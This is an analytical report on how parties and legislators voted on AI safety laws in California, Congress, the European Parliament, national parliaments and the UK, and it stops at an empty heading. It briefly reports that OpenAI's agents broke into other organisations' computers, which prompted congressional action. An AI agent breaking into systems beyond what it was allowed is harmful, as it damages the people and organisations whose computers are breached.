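Legislators who vote to make AI companies test their models may face opposition from the companies' super PACs at the next election, or see a governor of their own party veto the bill. Few have had to take that risk. The main federal bills on frontier developers had not reached a floor vote by the start of December 2026, so the recorded votes come from the states. California's are the most informative, because its legislature passed two such bills in successive years and the second required much less of companies.

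### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Democrats held the governorship and at least three-quarters of the seats in each chamber.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, and would have set up a state body to oversee them. The Senate first passed it 32–1, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats, so it is possible that no Republican voted for it. In the Assembly it got 48 votes, including those of Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis (FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024)).

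The decisive opposition to SB 1047 came from Democrats. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had also opposed. In his veto message, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in part, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but asked for rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

Newsom convened a working group, and Wiener used its report to write the 2025 bill, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. The attorney general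 can seek civil penalties. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for a yearly outside audit from 2030.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The title of his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), suggests he wanted people to see the law as good for the state's AI industry.

California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025 and by 29–8 in September (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). Republicans held only ten seats, so at least seven of them voted yes in May. At that point the bill protected employees who reported dangers at frontier developers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, and the first Senate committee to consider it had heard from no opponents. The Assembly later added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents (California Legislature's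 *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). LegiScan gives only totals for the Senate, but the eight senators who voted no in September were probably Republicans.

The Assembly's votes can be divided by party. The table takes two committee votes from Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025), a third from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), and the floor vote from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). The *Journal* lists members' names without their parties.

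| Assembly vote on SB 53, 2025 | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary committee, 1 July | 12–0 | 9–0 | 3–0 |
| Privacy committee, 16 July | 10–0 | 9–0, 2 not voting | 1–0, 3 not voting |
| Privacy committee, 11 September | 12–1 | 11–0 | 1–1, 2 not voting |
| Full Assembly, 12 September | 59–7 | 55–0, 5 not voting | 4–7, 9 not voting |

The floor vote was 59–7, but while 92% of Democrats voted yes, only 20% of Republicans did. That 72-point gap is much wider than any between Republican and Democratic voters on regulating AI. The nine Republicans who didn't vote were present, since all of them had voted for a gambling bill immediately beforehand. A California bill needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting, so members can withhold support by not voting, without a recorded no.

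One Republican stopped supporting the bill as the Assembly amended it. Ali Macedo voted for it on 1 July, a week before the amendments began, didn't vote on 16 July, and voted against it twice in September. Diane Dixon, also a Republican, voted for it all four times.

These votes support the view that agreement weakens once a bill puts even light duties on companies. They don't prove it, because Republican leaders in Washington spent part of the same summer trying to stop states from regulating AI, and Republicans in Sacramento may have followed their lead. The Sacramento Republicans split three ways on SB 53, though all 20 of them opposed a transport bill on the same day. The SB 53 vote was partisan, but less so than the 2021 vote on Colorado's insurance bill.

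Republican votes also made no difference to the result, which probably left members freer to vote as they liked. The same is true of New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, and Illinois's SB 315, because Democrats control the governorship and both chambers in those states too.

A Republican-controlled state would provide a much better test. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah might have been one, but he withdrew it. The next few years may not provide much of a test either, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. More states will be able to pass such laws without Republican support.

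### The bills in Congress

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before releasing it, and the department would then judge how likely various "adverse scenarios" were. According to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, the department could nationalise the technology if it found these scenarios likely enough. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes the bill more mildly as a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.

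This measure is much stronger than SB 53 because developers would have to deal with the government before release. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, saying that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

Hawley is an unusual Republican, so his name on a bill may not reflect his party's support for it. Reason claims that Republican bills tend to regulate the models, while Democratic bills target people who misuse them, but all four Republican-written bills it describes are Hawley's. Its account also shows much wider cross-party support on other AI subjects. Hawley's bill to keep AI companions away from minors has 12 co-sponsors, four of them Republicans, while Reason names only Blumenthal as a co-sponsor of the risk evaluation bill.

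In the House, the most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 270-page draft they released in June 2026 with support from two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin (Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*). The FRONTIER Act covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and would bar states from adding their own rules on these subjects.

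Trahan and Obernolte seem to have made a trade. Democrats would get federal duties on frontier developers, which they couldn't pass alone in a Republican Congress. Republicans who dislike regulation would get one national rule in place of many state ones, which the Senate had refused them 99–1 when they offered nothing in exchange. Such a trade can work even if the parties disagree about AI, as long as each wants what it gets more than it minds what it gives up. The deal can therefore fall apart if either side's bargaining position improves.

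A smaller House bill has no such trade, at least as Solender describes it. The bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI companies to include a "kill switch" that a person can activate. The switch's purpose is easy to explain, and voters of both parties liked the idea in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

The Senate negotiations are better evidence of what Republicans as a party might accept, because the party's leaders took part. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz negotiated with Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had led the effort to ban state AI laws a year earlier.

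US Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would have created a "duty of care", a legal obligation on developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test its products (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

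On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that disagreements had resurfaced. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and both Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee wouldn't act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

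Gold says the disagreement is over how far the bill should go. The negotiators had not settled how much power to give the government to block a release. Reuters could not determine which precautions would count as "reasonable", and a duty of care depends almost entirely on the meaning of that word.

Cruz and Klobuchar also described the bill differently in public. Cruz said it would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test them. If Cruz meant his description literally, the bill might not have covered models that break into other people's computers, the danger that had first alarmed Congress. This is only a guess about what divided them, since neither had published a text.

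The two also had little reason to compromise quickly. On 14 September Trump said that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, suggesting he wouldn't sign a bill. Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. A Republican senator would have had to accept new federal powers over companies, against the president's wishes, for a bill that was unlikely to become law. Democrats expected a good election and could hope for better terms in January.

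Still, on the same day that Trump spoke, Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Congress could set limits on the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". He was not treating AI safety as the other party's cause, even as the president treated the danger as a hoax. This is fair evidence for the view that a shared danger produces agreement. But the leaders entered talks only after a series of alarming incidents and resignations, and no bill resulted.

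Solender notes that Congress most often works across party lines in crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the Covid-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But a cross-party AI law would not prove that the parties agree on AI. Members of both parties passed the gun law in 2022, and four years later the parties' voters were still 41 points apart on gun violence.

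### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI, citing the NBC exit poll on AI and data centres.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of AI regulation, disputes how much AI mattered to voters. It cites an October *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Voters in a Gallup poll ranked the subject tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Cato also reports exit polls, though, in which 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

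Cato has the stronger argument about the result. AI had done badly in earlier polls that made voters choose between issues, and it ranked last in several of the NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. Ohio voters passed 21 local measures restricting data centres on the same ballot, so many of the 55% may have been thinking about electricity bills or nearby construction. Neither figure is much evidence of whether voters want the government to test frontier models.

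Another of Cato's findings matters more for future cross-party agreement. People who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to have voted Democratic. Some may have chosen Democrats because of AI, or Democratic voters, who had more reason to be unhappy with the way things were going, may have been readier to call any problem a major one. Politicians will probably act before they know which explanation is right. A Democrat reading the poll has reason to make AI a party issue, and a Republican may conclude that the party has already lost the voters who care about AI.

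Democrats have sent mixed signals so far. In November, Democratic members helped found the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's partner on the kill switch bill. The caucus plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress. Its existence is modest evidence of agreement, because joining commits a member to almost nothing and its two dozen members are about 6% of the House.

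By contrast, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The bill, which she may advance without Obernolte, would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

That is what one would expect if the original bill was a trade. In July Trahan needed Republican votes and agreed to limit state laws to get them. In January her party will control the House, and she can drop that concession. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has also published a plan for enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports (National Law Review). Democrats generally want such federal rules to be a minimum that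 states can exceed. For Republicans like Cruz, that removes the main attraction of a federal law.

### Sixty votes and a veto

Democrats will still be about four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster. The budget procedure Republicans used for the ban on state AI laws in 2025 avoids the filibuster, but Senate rules restrict it to measures with a real effect on spending or revenue, and a duty to test models would not easily qualify.

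The president's veto is the harder obstacle. Trump holds it until January 2029, and overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House, or all the Democrats and about 31 Republicans, as well as the 11 or so in the Senate. No other AI safety measure has come near that much Republican support in a recorded vote in Congress, apart from committee votes on bills with little to oppose.

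Each Democrat who votes against the party raises the number of Republican votes needed to pass a bill, and Democrats don't agree on a plan. The National Law Review lists disputes over licensing, liability and taxation, and proposals ranging from federal technical standards to charters for AI companies, similar to bank charters. According to the Review, the filibuster favours bills that already have sponsors from both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill. The FRONTIER Act may lose that advantage if Obernolte drops out.

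The easiest way to get a safety measure past a veto is to put it in a bill the president needs to sign, such as the annual defence bill or a spending bill. Legislators took this approach with the chip limits. But party leaders negotiate those packages together, and one determined chairman can keep a provision out, so this approach also works best for measures that some senior Republicans want.

This gives sponsors a good reason to look for partners in the other party only if they want a law before 2029. Democrats who expect a veto could also use their majority to pass the bill they prefer, such as Trahan's revised bill, make Republicans vote against it, and campaign on the result in 2028. That would be the House's first floor vote on comprehensive rules for frontier developers, and it may well divide along party lines even if many Republicans would have accepted the July version.

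Republicans face some pressure in the other direction. In an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. The Review suggests that heavy election losses could lead Republicans in Congress and the White House to reconsider. For now, it rates children's online safety and chip export controls as the most likely to become law, though neither is AI safety policy.

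## Party positions in the European Parliament and in European national parliaments

The European Parliament is the European Union's directly elected chamber, and it shares lawmaking with ministers from the 27 national governments. Its 720 members sit in groups of like-minded parties from different countries. The largest, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), has about a quarter of the seats, so every law needs votes from several groups, unlike in California's legislature, where Democrats can pass bills alone.

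The AI Act, the main European law on AI, bans some uses, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, and puts duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. It also sets rules for general-purpose models. Companies that train the most capable ones have to test them, reduce the risk of severe harm and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Those rules are AI safety policy, while most of the rest of the Act is closer to consumer protection.

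### The AI Act

The Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Kroet, 2024). The table takes the vote by group from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. For comparison, the last column uses the site's record of the June 2023 vote, when members adopted the Parliament's position for talks with the governments.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Share for, March 2024 | Share for, June 2023 |
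|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 14% | 39% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 91% | 98% |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 90% | 91% |
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 | 97% | 89% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38 | 8 | 13 | 64% | 61% |
| Identity and Democracy (radical right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 77% | 35% |
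| Members without a group | 20 | 7 | 9 | 56% | 63% |

A majority in every group except The Left voted for the AI Act, including the two groups to the right of the EPP, whose members were the least sympathetic to regulation from Brussels. In California, only 20% of Assembly Republicans voted for SB 53, a much lighter law.

After the European Parliament approved the AI Act, politicians competed for the credit. The S&D group claimed its members were the main reason the Act had passed, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wrote "Democracy one, Lobby zero", but also promised to regulate "as little as possible". Parties compete for credit like this on valence issues, and doing so here suggests they thought voters would like the result.

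The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against the final Act. Roll calls don't record reasons, but the change in voting since June 2023 suggests that the objection was to police use of facial recognition. The Parliament's 2023 position banned police from identifying people live in public places, with no exceptions. The EPP had tried to add exceptions and lost. The governments then insisted on them, and the final Act lets police use the technology to look for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes. Between the two votes, support fell by 25 percentage points in The Left and by 7 among the Greens, while it more than doubled in Identity and Democracy. The Left and the Pirate Party members who sat with the Greens had campaigned against the exceptions.

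The final text differed from the 2023 position in many other ways, so police powers can't account for the whole shift. But most of the opposition came from people who thought the Act allowed too much. In the votes on SB 53, by contrast, the Republicans who held out were, as far as anyone can tell, objecting to regulation. The Left is probably the European group most interested in restraining AI, though the vote totals alone would suggest it is the least interested.

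### The delay of 2026

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed delaying them as part of a wider effort to cut rules for business. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* describes the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI safety components in products covered by other EU safety laws have until August 2028. The Omnibus also bans apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a response to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI.

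A week before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, a vote on cutting business rules split the Parliament's usual centre coalition. The EPP passed cuts to companies' sustainability reporting rules with the groups to its right, by 382 votes to 249, according to Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025). The Left called this a "fascist-Conservative alliance". The Patriots for Europe, the group that most Identity and Democracy parties had joined after the 2024 election, welcomed it. If AI rules were simply another burden on business, the EPP could have passed the Omnibus with the same groups.

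The Parliament voted twice, on its own position in March 2026 and on the deal with the governments in June. The March figures come from counting the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), and the June figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Each entry gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

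| Group | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 9–25–3 | 8–31–2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 38–7–3 | 35–2–9 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 101–2–3 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe | 57–0–12 | 57–0–11 |
| European People's Party | 167–0–0 | 167–0–1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 74–0–0 | 13–0–62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 83–0–0 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 25–0–2 | 0–0–22 |
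| Members without a group | 15–11–0 | 9–14–5 |
| Total | 569–45–23 | 423–57–174 |

In March nearly all members outside The Left voted for the delay. By June most members to the right of the EPP had switched to abstaining, and the EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens supplied 373 of the 423 votes in favour. So the coalition that passed the AI Act also passed the delay, with fewer votes from the right than in 2024.

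The right abstained because it wanted the deal to go further. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, said his group found too little simplification in the deal and too little support for developing AI, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots asked the Parliament to reject the deal and lost by 135 votes to 468. The Greens and The Left objected that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, though both welcomed the ban on nudification apps. Three-quarters of the Greens who voted still backed the deal.

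Renew also thought the simplification too modest, but none of its members voted against the deal, which one of them, the Irish member Michael McNamara, had helped to negotiate. A group's opinion of the text therefore doesn't fully explain its vote. Abstentions don't count towards the result in such votes, so the ECR and the Patriots could abstain and let the delay through without taking responsibility for the rules that remained.

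### Which provisions divided the groups

The votes on amendments are a better test of whether the EPP would side with the right, because they separate the disputed points from a package with something for everyone. In March, all the amendments from the ECR, the Patriots, Europe of Sovereign Nations and The Left failed or lapsed, according to the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026).

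| Amendment or clause | Proposed by | For–against–abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Let smaller firms meet several high-risk duties in a simplified way | Patriots | 206–427–8 |
| Limit that relief to AI trained on computers in the EU | Patriots | 112–479–38 |
| Delete the change that gives the AI Office more supervision | Patriots | 195–443–0 |
| Amend the exemption for research and testing | ECR | 162–406–57 |
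| Delete the extra time to label AI-generated content | The Left | 67–540–33 |
| Amend the clause setting the new high-risk dates | The Left | 66–552–18 |

The three groups to the right of the EPP had 184 members voting in the final vote that day, and their amendments mostly got around 200 votes. With the EPP's 167 members, they would have had about 350 votes and won. The EPP evidently voted with the centre and left against them, even on relief for small firms, which a pro-business group might be expected to support. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who steered the Omnibus through the Parliament with McNamara, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The EPP wanted a pause, but it kept to the terms it had agreed with the other centre groups.

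The Parliament is still split along left–right lines over burdens on business, with about 200 members wanting lighter duties and about 70 wanting no delay. It divided similarly over who enforces the rules. The Patriots tried to stop the AI Office in Brussels from taking over supervision of some AI systems built on general-purpose models. Their parties usually want powers to stay with national governments, so the vote reflects their view of Brussels more than their view of AI. American Republicans and Democrats who want to protect state laws from a federal rule make a similar argument, although the issue divides the two parties less neatly.

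No group proposed amending Articles 51 to 56, which contain the duties on general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. This is only modest evidence of agreement, because the Omnibus hardly touched those duties and members usually amend the parts of a law that a proposal opens. One ECR proposal might have affected the duties indirectly. Before the June vote, the group wanted the Act to state that it didn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to Pisonero Hernàndez's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. The effect is hard to judge because the Act already exempted much of this work. But frontier developers run their most capable models internally for months before release, and a broad exemption would matter most during that period.

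The serious dispute over general-purpose models was between the Parliament and some governments in late 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The Parliament had already voted for binding rules, and the governments gave way in December. All 27 governments had approved the AI Act by February 2024.

Some parties were on both sides of this argument. Robert Habeck, a Green, ran Germany's economics ministry, one of the two ministries responsible for AI policy. Five months earlier, 65 of the 66 Green members who voted in the European Parliament had backed binding rules, and 58 of 64 did so again in March 2024. In France, President Emmanuel Macron's government also tried to soften the rules. French members of the European Parliament then voted 65–7 for the Act, with one abstention, so nearly all of Macron's allies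 among them must have supported it.

The German position was a compromise among three coalition parties, of which the liberal Free Democrats, who ran the digital ministry, most wanted light rules. Habeck's ministry may have accepted lighter rules than his party wanted. Governments also hear more than the European Parliament does from national companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were trying to build models of this kind. A party's position on the most capable models seems to have depended partly on whether its politicians were in a national ministry or in the European Parliament.

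### How parties in 33 parliaments talk about AI and work

Votes in the European Parliament can't show what national parties argue at home. The broadest evidence on that is Chueri and Törnberg's study of speeches in 33 parliaments, 20 of them European. The study is about AI and work, so it applies to AI safety policy only by analogy.

The speeches come from lower houses and single-chamber parliaments. A search for AI terms in many languages found 19,411 possibly relevant speeches among the 1.5 million. A language model then classified each of these, in its original language and without information about the speaker's party family, by whether it connected AI with work. For the 5,317 that did, the model also recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker proposed. A speech could count under more than one heading.

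To check the model, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand and agreed with it on relevance in 97.8% of them. A second person coded 190 cases chosen to be difficult and agreed in 85.8%. Those are good results for this kind of task, though sorting by proposal was less accurate than sorting by relevance.

Chueri and Törnberg expected parties to interpret AI according to the views they already held. The percentages in the table are estimates for speeches that clearly present AI as a threat or an opportunity.

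| Party family | What they expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, with firm limits on use | About 90% mention a threat, and regulation is the main proposal |
| Greens | Threat, with limits and some openness to adoption | Lean towards threat, and split evenly between regulation and investment |
| Social democrats | Threat, with managed adaptation | Threat and opportunity about equally, and mostly investment |
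| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | Opportunity, with investment and training | 80–86% mention an opportunity, about a third a threat |
| Radical right | Unclear, with some use of threat | Close to the mainstream right |

Researchers expected parties to argue more over whether to speed up or restrain AI than over whether to compensate people who lose their jobs. They were right, since hardly anyone proposed compensation.

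The radical right was the hardest party family to predict. Earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties, which gives these parties a reason to campaign against AI. Instead, they mostly talk about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. Bannon and Hawley have campaigned against AI in the United States, but few of their European counterparts seem to have done the same.

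Parties hardly differed in how much they talked about AI and work, so no party family owns the issue yet. It still takes up a small but growing share of speeches. Speeches that might concern AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18% to 34%.

The largest topic among proposals for regulation and restriction was copyright and the protection of creative workers (36.1%), followed by protection against job loss (27.2%). The smallest was the use of algorithms to manage workers and human oversight of those algorithms (13%).

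The party families line up much as the groups did over the Omnibus, with The Left wanting more restraint and the groups to the right of the EPP wanting less. But the analogy fits the vote on the AI Act itself poorly. Social democrats, who lean towards promoting AI when they talk about work, voted 129–0 for the Act, and more than three-quarters of Identity and Democracy's voting members also voted for it. One reason may be that a politician can want companies to use AI everywhere and also want someone to check that the most capable models are safe. Chueri and Törnberg note that speeches don't measure what parties enact, since coalition bargaining, courts and organised interests all shape laws.

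*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) offers a second rough comparison, this time with voters. It reports a survey of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States on how developers should adjust what AI systems produce. In both countries, accuracy and safety had the most support. Correcting bias and presenting a better world than the real one had less, particularly in Germany. The survey covered the content of answers, not the testing of models, but the results fit the idea that people agree more easily on preventing harm than on fairness.

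### Parties in office

In the same study, governing parties spoke of AI more favourably than opposition parties, though ideology mattered more than holding office. Chueri and Törnberg didn't follow parties as they entered or left office, so the gap may reflect other differences between parties that win elections and those that lose them.

Two cases from the June 2026 vote on the Omnibus are suggestive. The Sweden Democrats belong to the ECR, where 83% of voting members abstained. But all 21 Swedish members voted and none abstained, and nobody in the ECR voted against the deal, so the three Sweden Democrats must have voted for it. At home, their party kept a centre-right government in power without joining it. The study left such support parties out of its comparison. Czech members voted 17–0 for the deal with two abstentions, so most members from ANO, a Patriots party, almost certainly supported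 it. ANO had been in opposition for four years before its leader, Andrej Babiš, became prime minister in December 2025.

Governments had negotiated the deal alongside the Parliament, so a party that governs, or keeps a government in office, would have opposed its own side's work by voting against the deal. Swedish members may also have wanted to support Kokalari, a fellow Swede from the prime minister's party. It is less likely that these two parties cared more about the text than their allies did.

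France is an exception, because its members backed the AI Act heavily but two years later, in June, only 7 voted in favour, with 9 against and 57 abstentions. Marine Le Pen's National Rally, which sits with the Patriots, probably accounts for about half of the abstentions. But according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*, the French members of Renew, who are Macron's allies, and the French Socialists also largely abstained. In March, 11 of Renew's 12 abstentions came from members elected in France, although the group's French leader, Valérie Hayer, voted in favour. Three French Socialists who voted for the Parliament's position that day later recorded that they had meant to abstain.

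## Governments and oppositions in the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Brazil

Parties in the European Parliament sometimes seemed to vote the way their governments at home needed. Britain, Canada, South Korea and Japan have each changed president or prime minister while working on AI policy, which makes it easier to see how holding office affects a party's position. Brazil has had the same president throughout, but its Congress has taken up both an AI bill and a bill on large technology companies, with very different results.

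| Country and measure | Who proposed it | How the opposition voted | What people disputed | After the government changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: no AI safety law | Labour promised one in 2024, and committees and backbenchers have since asked for it | No vote on such a law | Whether to legislate, and whether to have a single AI regulator | Labour kept the Conservatives' institute and renamed it |
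| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 | Liberal government | No final vote | How much the law left undefined | The Liberals stayed in office under a new leader and didn't revive it |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, 2024 | Members of both main parties | Almost entirely in favour, 260–1 overall | Exemption for defence, burdens on companies | The former opposition won the presidency and kept the law, but delayed fines |
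| Japan: AI promotion law, 2025 | Liberal Democratic and Komeito cabinet | Largest opposition party for, Communists against | Whether a law that only promotes AI protects people | The Liberal Democrats stayed in office under a new leader and carried the law out |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | President of the Senate | The Senate recorded no names, and the Chamber hasn't voted | Copyright payments, social media algorithms | No change yet |

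No general AI law has reached a final vote in Britain, Canada or Brazil, so it is hard to say how opposition parties there would vote if their governments pushed for one.

### The United Kingdom

In 2023, Britain's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit and founded an AI safety institute, which tested models that companies chose to share with it. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles, each in its own field, and did not propose a law on frontier developers.

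Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The party won a majority large enough to pass such a law without other parties' support, but it never published a bill. In autumn 2025 a witness told Parliament, in evidence published on its website, that the government had reportedly delayed even the consultation. The witness added that ministers wanted to cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's". Mondaq's legal briefing *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no movement since Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister.

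Labour kept the institute, but in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. That narrowed it to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which few politicians in any party want to be seen ignoring. Republican votes in Colorado and Illinois had fallen when discrimination was involved, so the new remit probably made the institute easier for a future right-wing government to keep. But the institute gained no powers, and the Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee it access to models before release.

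The loudest demands for a law have come from committees and backbenchers. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee has six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one independent peer.

Most of the report is about discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, which fall outside AI safety policy, but parts of it do concern AI safety. In its announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee objected that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. It also wanted the law to prohibit some uses outright, with a public consultation on the details. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*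 lists the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, among the proposed prohibitions. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitment.

The business committee's report of 18 November deals much more directly with frontier developers. The committee's 11 members, seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. They call for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be able to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment,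 and require independent checks of companies' safety claims.

These powers go well beyond California's SB 53, which most Assembly Republicans declined to support. Two Conservatives sit on the committee that asked for the powers. However, select committees usually work by consensus, their members don't speak for their parties, and governments can ignore their recommendations. Endorsing a committee report is politically easier for a Conservative MP than voting for a law that was about to take effect was for a Californian Republican.

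Conservatives in the House of Lords disagree about how to regulate AI. In a debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Holmes said there was a case for an AI bill covering every sector. Lord Harper, defending the policy of the government he had served in, wanted existing regulators to apply principles and opposed a single AI regulator. The Labour government's position is now close to Harper's, since it also rejects a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

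Labour members are also pressing their own ministers. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence and monitor the resources companies would need to develop it. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the text, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Sobel's bill lacks that help. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, led a Commons debate on AI risks in November and argued that regulation had fallen behind (Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*).

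### The British cyber bill

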